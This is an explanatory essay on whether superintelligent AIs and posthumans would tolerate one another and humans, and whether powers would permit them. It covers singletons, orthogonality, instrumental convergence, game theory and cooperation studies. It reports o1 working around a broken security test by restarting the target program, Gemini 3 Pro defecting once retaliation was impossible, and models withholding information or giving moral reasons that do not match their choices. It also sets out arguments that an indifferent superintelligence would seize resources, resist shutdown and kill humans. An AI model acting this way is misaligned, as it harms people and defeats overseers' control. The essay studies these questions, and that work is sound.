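# Would superintelligent beings tolerate one another, and would the world let them exist?

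## The beings in question and what tolerating or permitting them means

A superintelligence is a being, or a system acting as one, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could be a computer program or a posthuman, a being that descends from humans or was once human, and whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about how such beings would treat one another and everyone weaker, and about whether people in power would let them come to exist.

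The definition is demanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, excludes a chess computer, which is good at one thing. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which do what no individual could but hang together too loosely to count as one intellect. (Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.)

As of the end of 2026, no publicly known AI system meets the definition. The evaluation group METR (November 2026) found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These tasks have checkable results and mostly involve software. Anthropic (November 2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional 41.3% of the time on a test made of real freelance projects.

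### How the question arose

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good welcomed this prospect and opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His main proviso was that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

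The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had left out the disturbing part. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, counted human extinction among the possible results, and mentioned Good's rule about treating one's inferiors as one would want one's superiors to treat oneself. He also doubted that anyone could prevent superhuman intelligence, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that, he argued, a law against it only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

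In the early 2000s, bioethicists had a mostly separate dispute over altered humans. Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that changing human nature could undermine the basis of equal rights. That same year, George Annas and two other lawyers proposed a treaty against cloning and inheritable genetic changes, partly because they feared that altered and unaltered humans would eventually attack each other. Defenders of enhancement replied that societies already govern people of very unequal abilities under the same laws.

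Bostrom's concept of a singleton gave both disputes a common frame. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code could also become a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another and they could detect cheats. Joining would then benefit agents, so more would join, and the code might end up governing everyone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this would have the large benefit of ending arms races, but he also saw a large danger. If a singleton went bad, there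 would be no neighbouring states to overtake it or take in its refugees, as there are when one state among many goes bad.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several superintelligences hold power and none controls the rest. The number of minds does not determine which outcome holds, because a singleton might contain millions of superintelligences with conflicting aims, as long as one agency enforces the rules among them. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Koichi Takahashi, 2023) describes a multipolar scenario in which treaties or the agents' own interactions prevent any one agent from becoming able to counter every move its opponents could make, but a later shift in power could still produce a singleton.

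Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes two further ideas about what these beings would want. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The claim is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will find easy to build. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. A machine that wants to compute digits of pi and a machine that wants to cure diseases both do better if they survive, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Bostrom adds that where other superintelligences may exist, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for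 seeking these means in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its builders or those it affects do not want. A system that faithfully serves a dictator, as its builder intended, is still misaligned from the point of view of everyone under the dictator's rule.

### Artificial minds and altered humans

Carlsmith (2021) says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves calls for extreme caution, whether they are artificial or biological. But the two kinds would differ in several ways that change the arguments about them.

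The most obvious difference between artificial minds and genetically enhanced humans is that artificial minds can be copied. They are software, so once one exists, a second costs little beyond the hardware it runs on. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a human pregnancy takes nine months and yields a baby, while a computer could immediately replace a deleted mind with a mature one of the latest edition. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. If copying went on until each new mind earned only what it cost to run, wages could fall below what a human needs to live. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either restrict their production or give up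 the rule of one person, one vote. Genetically enhanced humans have to grow up, so they pose no such problem on that timescale.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that digital minds with humanlike abilities would also think at least thousands of times faster than people do. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, as Carlsmith notes, and modern processors run at around two billion cycles a second, though that ratio of roughly ten million to one does not measure how much faster a digital mind would think. An enhanced brain made of neurons would gain far less speed. If a society of digital minds lived a thousand times faster than humans and fought one war in every century of its own experience, it would go to war about every five weeks by the human calendar. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that an ordinary human lifespan would be safe only under a peace far more stable than any in history.

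The boundaries between artificial minds could also be loose. They might swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities, making a population of them more like what Bostrom calls a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests sorting such a population by final goals instead of by bodies or memories. By that standard, a thousand copies with one goal are strategically a single agent, and deleting one would hardly count as a death. But physical limits make it harder for copies to act as one agent. Takahashi observes that signals between distant copies take time, and that the failure of one member of a distributed network can make it impossible to guarantee agreement within a finite time. Widely scattered copies would sometimes have to act on their own, and whether they would remain allied is an open question.

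Enhanced humans and AI systems also differ in their legal status and family ties. The enhanced child of human citizens would be a legal person from birth, with relatives and a future right to vote, whereas an AI system today is property. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the instincts that usually protect a child may be missing when a firm or a state makes a mind for profit. They also suggest that groups of closely related copies might hold rights and responsibilities jointly, an arrangement with no clear counterpart among humans. Kinship with humans would not necessarily make posthumans gentler than AI systems. Vinge reports a reviewer's worry that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". He adds that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

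An upload, a human mind scanned and run on a computer, falls between the two. It is a posthuman because it was once human, with a family and perhaps a claim to its old citizenship, but it can be copied and sped up like any other program. Bostrom thinks it might keep the original person's motives, though scanning or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

### Four questions that come apart

Much of the public argument is about whether these beings would be safe or dangerous, which combines at least four separate questions: would such a being kill weaker beings, would it accept equals, could law and norms constrain it, and would the existing powers allow it to arise?

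Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence whose only final goal is to keep every living human safe, and it harms nobody. A year later, a second laboratory is about to switch on a system with other aims, and the first superintelligence erases it because something that strong might one day endanger people. No court can punish the erasure or prevent the next one. The government had licensed the first project without much worry, since its inspectors had asked only whether the machine would hurt people. They had permitted a being that tolerates humans but not its equals. The case is invented, but Bostrom's 2003 paper allows for it: the first superintelligence might be able to kill all other agents, persuade them to change course or block whatever they attempt, and a friendly top goal does not by itself require it to leave a competitor alone.

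Whether a superintelligent being would spare the weak or accept equals depends on what it would choose. Law and prevention concern what others could make it do or stop it from doing. Arguments about the being's character are therefore little help in judging enforcement, and even if governments could shut a project down, that would not show how the finished system would behave.

### Toleration and permission

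Toleration here means leaving another agent alive and free to act when one could remove it and would gain something by doing so. The gain may be in resources or safety, for example, but another reason outweighs it. If the definition required a net gain from removal, an agent that consistently pursues its goals would never tolerate anyone, because it would always take that gain.

Philosophers usually define toleration with religious minorities in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* lists three conditions: the agent judges a thing negatively, has the power to negate it, and deliberately refrains. Restraint out of fear or self-interest does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* also includes forms based on calculation. In one, a dominant party permits a weaker one to live in its own way if the weaker party accepts its inferior place, as under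 the Edict of Nantes of 1598. The dominant party may do this simply because every alternative would be worse for it. In another, groups of roughly equal power put up with each other for the sake of peace, as in the Augsburg settlement of 1555. That arrangement may fail once the balance of power changes, because the stronger group may no longer see a reason to keep it.

The broader usage suits superintelligence better, because a human whom a machine spares out of prudence is still alive. It matters a great deal, however, how long the machine will have reason to be prudent.

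Indifference, inability and friendship can each look like toleration from outside. An indifferent being would gain nothing from removing another, perhaps because the two want nothing in common, so an observer cannot infer from its peacefulness what it would do if they came to want the same thing. A being may also be unable to remove another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a powerless minority can be tolerant in outlook if it would not use power even if it had it, but outsiders have little means of telling whether an AI system too weak to remove anyone has that outlook or is only waiting until it is stronger. A friend values the other's survival for its own sake, whereas a being that merely tolerates another would prefer it gone and holds back for some further reason.

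Permission concerns a being that does not yet exist. The existing powers permit a superintelligence when they could prevent its creation but choose not to. If Vinge is right that bans cannot work, governments that watch one arrive have not permitted it in this sense, because they could not have stopped it, whatever they thought of it.

### Rivals, promises and preventive attack

A rival is an agent with different aims that is, or may become, strong enough to block one's own. Two rivals may both want peace and still fight. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of how this happens. In the table, A's result comes first and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative.

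| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the peace, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This happens even if neither side is malicious, and greater intelligence does not help either side unless the payoffs change. Real rivals may face different payoffs. If attacking a peaceful neighbour brought 2 instead of 5, each side would do best to keep the peace as long as it expected the other to do so.

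An obvious remedy is a promise, but this runs into the commitment problem, which is that one side cannot make a promise the other can rely on if it will later benefit from breaking it. The problem is worst during a power shift, a change in relative strength that will let one side demand more later than it can now. Suppose A will be ten times as strong as B next year and offers B half of everything forever. B may believe that A means it today and still expect A to take the rest once it can. So B may prefer a preventive attack, which means attacking now because the target is likely to be stronger later. An existing government facing an unfinished superintelligence is in B's position, and so is a finished superintelligence facing a competitor still under construction.

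Courts make many human promises reliable, and social norms help where courts do not reach. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Its force depends on people caring about that disapproval or needing the cooperation of those who disapprove. A posthuman with a human upbringing might well care, but in Bostrom's view an artificial mind need not value reputation for its own sake. The norm would then bind it only while it needs something from the others.

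## Whether greater intelligence makes a being peaceful

A being that needs nothing from others might still leave them alone. Many people expect a superintelligence to do so because they find it hard to imagine a mind that understands everything and still massacres people. They give three arguments: such a mind would discover moral truth and act on it, it would understand suffering too fully to ignore it, and it would see that cooperation is in its interest.

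The expectation that greater intelligence makes a being peaceful may come partly from the word "intelligent". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) notes that laypeople associate intelligence with being careful and correct, and its absence with dishonesty and unreliability. AI researchers do not mean to imply these virtues when they use the word.

### Discovering moral truth

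The moral-truth argument needs five premises:

1. Some moral claims are true for every agent, whatever it happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
3. Anyone who fully grasps a moral truth feels some pull to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, that pull would outweigh every other aim.
5. The true morality forbids massacring weaker beings.

The fifth premise gets the least attention, and it can't be taken for granted. Muehlhauser and Helm consider what a very powerful machine would do if it followed various moral theories exactly. A machine that valued only pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience forever. One that aimed to minimise human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly. A believer in moral truth can answer that these theories are false, but would need to know quite a lot about the true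 one to be sure that humans would survive its discovery.

The main reply to the argument is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom observes that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, so better search makes a mind better at getting what it already wants, even if all it wants is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

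Moral discoveries threaten this view only if a belief can motivate action by itself. David Hume held that it cannot, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know that massacre is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Hume's position supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without holding those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system that steers the world towards a goal without having anything resembling human beliefs and desires.

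Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers intend. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still plan extremely well around his preference.

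Many moral philosophers think that moral knowledge can motivate by itself, so someone who claims to see that an act is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it has not really seen that it is wrong. *The domain of orthogonality* bases a counter-reply on this view. Bostrom's thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. If moral truths motivate whoever understands them, a large share of these combinations are impossible, because no mind intelligent enough to find the truths could keep a goal that conflicts with them.

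Bostrom answers that a mind could plan impeccably and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand morality fully. But a superintelligence by definition excels at nearly all cognitive tasks, and understanding ethics looks like one of them. Anyone who defends Bostrom's answer must either count ethics among the exceptions or hold that a machine could win every argument in moral philosophy without the kind of understanding that motivates people. The suggestion that a mind could have no beliefs or desires is weaker, because means-ends reasoning seems to require something that functions as a desire.

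That leaves the overriding desire as Bostrom's strongest route. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that this route requires that an agent can have final goals that dominate everything else it does and stay fixed as it changes. Stuart Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He also argues that people able to build a human-level AI could give any of a broad spectrum of goals to that AI and to any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

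The argument from moral truth that every superintelligence would be peaceful needs all five premises, while Bostrom needs only one of his routes to work, and only for some minds. That would show only that peace isn't guaranteed, not that a violent superintelligence is likely.

### Feeling what others feel

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) bases his case on empathy. For Pearce, intelligence includes the ability to represent what an experience is like for the one who has it, which IQ tests don't measure. He grants that benevolence and intelligence look unrelated at first, since some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer. But he argues that sociopaths represent the pain itself badly, and he considers this an intellectual failure to grasp an objective feature of the world. Most people share the failing to some degree, because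 evolution favoured creatures who treat themselves as the centre of things.

Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with a perfected form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which a person who sees somebody get hurt may feel the pain too. It would feel every creature's pain as its own, so it could not wantonly hurt anyone.

Pearce's argument assumes that complete intelligence includes this ability, that representing pain accurately means feeling it, and that whoever feels another's pain will try to relieve it. Bostrom could accept that such a being would be gentle but deny that every superintelligence must be like it. Pearce agrees with him about digital machines. He thinks that digital computers have no consciousness and never will in any important sense, so a powerful one might fill the universe with bliss or misery "without the slightest insight" into what it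 was doing. He acknowledges that his theory of consciousness is outside the mainstream. His argument is therefore no reason to expect the AI systems that companies are building to be peaceful.

This is more relevant to posthumans, provided they can still feel others' pain. Pearce describes a future biohacker who adds a gene to improve learning, finds that it also increases sensitivity to pain, and adds another to dull the pain. Posthumans could presumably dull the pain they share with others in the same way.

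Even perfectly compassionate beings might not keep humans alive in their current form. Pearce himself warns that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, because people who want above all to end suffering might conclude that they should end life. He expects full-spectrum superintelligences to reason better than that, but adds that they might rearrange a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel". Someone who would rather stay human may see little difference between that and being killed.

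### Seeing that cooperation pays

The cooperation argument assumes that others can reward or punish the superintelligence, that it will deal with them again, that the later gains outweigh what it could seize now, and that it is clever enough to work this out. The argument does not depend on moral truth or compassion.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make peace the better choice. The payoffs are again 3 for mutual peace, 5 for attacking a peaceful neighbour and 1 for mutual attack. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and that each side attacks forever once the other has attacked. Keeping the peace then yields an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*), and attacking at once yields 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace yields at least as much whenever *d* is one half or more.

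Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Joshua Fox's objection that benevolence of this kind depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, which humans may lack with a superintelligence. Fox's example was how humans treat horses. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, and that a superintelligence might defeat itself if it destroyed the conditions its own goals depend on. He also doubts that a superintelligence could last without adapting to the pressures that have made humans more benevolent. But he agrees with Fox that nobody should count on benevolence emerging by itself. He is right to be cautious, because some goals, such as computing digits of pi, don't require other beings in the way that winning at chess may, and the later collapse of a murderous superintelligence would not help its victims.

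The best evidence for the cooperation argument comes from experiments on people. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos studied 792 university students. They measured intelligence with the Raven test, a set of pattern puzzles, and in some sessions separated higher and lower scorers without telling them what the split was based on. Two days after the test, the students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners from their own group. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

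When each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, the two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% in the higher-scoring group and ended at about 40% in the lower-scoring one.

The higher scorers do not seem to have been kinder. Both groups were equally likely to agree that they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice, and higher scorers punished defection at least as reliably. But higher scorers were more consistent, while lower scorers more often broke off cooperation that was going well for an immediate gain of 2 units. In the shorter game, where the chance of another round was 50%, cooperation stayed low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. In the longer game, steady cooperation with a partner who punishes defection forever earns 192 units on average, compared with 125 for defecting at once. In the shorter game, it earns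 96, compared with 75, so cooperation could still earn more, but by a much smaller margin. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators".

The players were roughly equal and had equal stakes. Each could retaliate in the next round, and none could put a partner permanently out of action. A massacre permanently removes its victims, so the attackers don't have to consider retaliation from them, however likely another round would otherwise have been.

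Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 100 people play the same dilemma and showed some of them their own Raven score and their partner's approximate score. Knowing the scores cut the odds that the higher scorer in a pair would open with cooperation by almost 80%, or about 12 percentage points, and the effect grew with the gap between their scores. The lower scorers earned less from opening rounds, while the higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers did not trust their partners to understand the game.

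In another game, two players had to settle on one of two outcomes, each of which favoured one player. Higher scorers who knew of their advantage pressed harder for the outcome they preferred. They stopped doing so when the disfavoured player stood to get much less, perhaps because they expected more resistance. The students' scores differed by only a few puzzles, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to the far larger gap between a human and a superintelligence, though a superintelligence would certainly know of its advantage.

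### Intelligence and violence among people

Records of violent crime seem to support the optimistic view that greater intelligence makes a being more peaceful. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, compared the conscription tests and court records of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. On a nine-point scale with an average of 5, the brothers in this population averaged 5.2 if they had no violent conviction and 3.8 if they had at least one. Family background explains part of the difference. The link was only about half as strong between full brothers, though errors in the test account for some of that drop. *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* describes a 2015 study of more than 20,000 Finnish men, by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, in which the odds of offending fell almost in a straight line as IQ rose.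 Intelligence seems to matter less among people who are already violent. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* concludes that it is not necessarily relevant to understanding their aggression or psychopathic traits.

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall cited the link between low IQ and crime as partial evidence that machines may be more moral than people. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the link. One common explanation is that children with low scores struggle at school and then get into trouble, which has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

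Court records also include only illegal violence that ends in a conviction. Pearce estimates that people killed more than 100 million others in the twentieth century. Armies and governments did much of that killing, and few of those who planned it appeared in a crime register.

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes people kind. In 1995 it released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people. Wood (2024), in *Dateline*, notes that the cult had recruited so many graduates of leading universities that people called it "the religion for the elite". It had also acquired explosives, hydrogen cyanide and a Russian military helicopter, and wanted to cause far more destruction than it did.

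The cult refutes the claim that able people invariably turn out kind, though one case does not overturn a statistical pattern. Its members expected the attack to hasten the end of the world and reveal their leader as a divine figure. A defender of the moral-truth argument can fairly reply that a superintelligence would not have believed this. The case is a bigger problem for the cooperation argument, because people who expect the world to end soon have little reason to value future dealings with their neighbours, and a superintelligence might discount those dealings for sounder reasons. Wood adds that the cult failed to cause widespread chaos because its members lacked the skills. Greater intelligence would have made them deadlier unless it also cured their delusions, which it might have done.

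### Whether more capable AI models behave better

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give weaker and stronger models the same problems. The findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' judgments about whom a driverless car should spare are closer to people's and vary less. But the improvement is slow. The reported exponent of 0.10 implies that a model ten times as large is only about a fifth closer. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested which broad moral concerns models rely on and found that models differ from one another and from people, and that these differences grow with capability. The two results may be compatible, since minds can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Convergence with human judgments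 would be weak evidence that models are discovering moral truth, because they learn from human writing and may be getting better at reproducing what people think.

Speaking well about morality does not prove that a being will act well. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated moral justifications that did not match their choices.

Evidence on honesty and safety is just as mixed. According to *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), better reasoning goes with less truthfulness in small models, but past a certain size the two improve together. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a test using a lie detector that caught 99% of lies. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a small model to 14% in a very large one of the same family. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are more susceptible to harmful training. We would expect this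 under the orthogonality thesis, since a better learner can also learn bad aims more easily.

Researchers use games to test how models treat others when their interests conflict. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than traditional models in games where each player can benefit from the others' contributions without making any. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict. They gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information the other copies held. Sharing carried no penalty, and the researchers instructed the copies to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work but had been failing to share. Across eight models,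 capability hardly predicted performance, although eight are too few to rule out a moderate link. A small payment for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were similarly good at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation, so capability may increase cooperation when training is similar. Neither Affonso nor Yadav and colleagues tested the flagship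 models of late 2026.

Affonso also compared how models behaved in the tenth and final round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and more than half of ninth rounds but never in the last, so its earlier play would have given a partner little warning.

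## Why a superintelligence without malice might still kill

When Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, it need not have disliked its partner, because defecting simply scored more points. The best-known argument that a superintelligence would kill people also does without malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put it in one line: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". His colleague Nate Soares gives the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?*. With its assumptions made explicit, it runs as follows:

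1. The superintelligence's goals give no weight to whether others live.
2. Others use resources that it wants, or might interfere with its plans.
3. In particular, people who built one superintelligence could build a second.
4. It is able to remove them.
5. Removing them costs it less than living with them.

If all this is true, the superintelligence gains by removing everyone else. To conclude that it will do so, we must also assume that it acts on any net gain, however small. Much of the dispute depends on this assumption, even though it looks harmless.

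### Why different goals lead to the same means

A machine that only wants to compute digits of pi has no malice toward anyone, but instrumental convergence is a reason to expect it to want other people's resources, since resources are among the means that help achieve almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called the pursuit of these means "drives", tendencies that will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

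In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats most of these means as forms of power, which he understands as the range of prospects an agent can bring about. A living agent can always do nothing, so its options include whatever would have happened if it had died, and usually much else. Free information cannot narrow its options, since it can ignore what it learns. Money and energy give it more options for almost any purpose. Keeping its present goals is also useful, because if an agent that wants more paperclips comes to want fewer, there will probably be fewer paperclips.

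Benson-Tilsen and Soares used a formal model to examine the hope that a machine with no interest in humans would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. The agent shares out its resources among the regions, acts in each one, and scores the final result by adding up a value for every region:

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

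A superintelligence is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score it is trying to maximize. Suppose humans live in such a region, and the superintelligence could borrow some spare energy, build solar panels there and end up with more energy than it borrowed. Doing this cannot lower its score, and raises it if the extra energy makes a better plan possible elsewhere. So the superintelligence has a reason to leave the humans alone only if it has no use for what it could extract. It trades with others only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

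The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares more or less admit. The model has one decision-maker, which always picks the best available plan. Real agents may want several things at once, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this makes a large difference. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The usefulness of power for most goals does not show that most agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument that a superintelligence without malice might kill depends on a claim at least as strong as this last one.

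Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that supports instrumental convergence by counting possible goals. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of ten permanent situations, one of which is being switched off. If the values it attaches to them are shuffled, being switched off comes out best in only one case in ten, so most such agents would resist it. Thorstad replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep. If that is absurd, then counting possible goals is a poor guide to real agents, which get their goals from training. Gallow assumes in *Instrumental Divergence* that desires are random, but still finds only biases towards certain kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance.

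Tarsney is more sympathetic, but he proves that no ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals in every case. Given the same two kinds of power, an agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect may choose the one that better protects it against the few bad outcomes, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless may choose the one that gives it a better chance at the few good ones. The prediction that an agent will seek power is most reliable when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many powers, where no agent can expect to gain that much.

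### Whether its goals would ignore everyone else

A machine's goals can go wrong and still give people some weight. Thorstad's example is a system that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea. He grants that training can produce goals nobody intended. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But that was a very simple system, and he argues that no known failure of this kind comes close to the one required by the argument that a superintelligence would kill people.

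Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated by 2026, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that modern systems don't take instructions as literally as older thought experiments assumed, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, since models' moral explanations don't always match their choices.

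Soares is much more pessimistic. He holds that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes vastly more capable, is almost as hard as giving it all the right goals. If he is right, partial success is unlikely. But he only states this view and points to further reading, and his post is mainly about the narrower question of why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them.

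### What people have that a machine might want

The Sun is the most valuable resource nearby. As *On Eating the Sun* notes, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and mass and energy limit how much any computer can compute. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass.

Living things would yield even less energy. Soares estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. By that estimate, burning all life on Earth would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than half a millisecond. Soares argues that a superintelligence could still take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses. Even if it took only the Sun's energy, people would die, because a shell of solar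 collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere, would leave Earth to freeze.

The machine could leave a gap in the shell. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

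Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its solar collectors for that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect the money. Yudkowsky argues that powerful agents do not normally give up even a small part of their wealth for a purpose they have no interest in. This is consistent with Arnault giving money to causes he does care about.

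He adds that if the machine did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take more.

All this assumes that the machine wants as much sunlight as it can get, when it might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky answers that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel would consider this a failure and build a more ambitious AI. He also points to a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. The episode shows that training on hard problems can produce persistence, but o1 was persistent about a task somebody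 had given it, which is different from wanting as much energy as possible. Yudkowsky's point about commercial pressure is stronger, because it holds even if only one developer builds a system with unlimited ambitions.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

In a reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI might spare people because their resources are worth so little. He guessed that killing humans would increase the resources available to an AI by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment or to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would therefore outweigh the gain from using their resources. Christiano thought such a preference plausible, because the process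 that forms an AI's preferences is messy and there are many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

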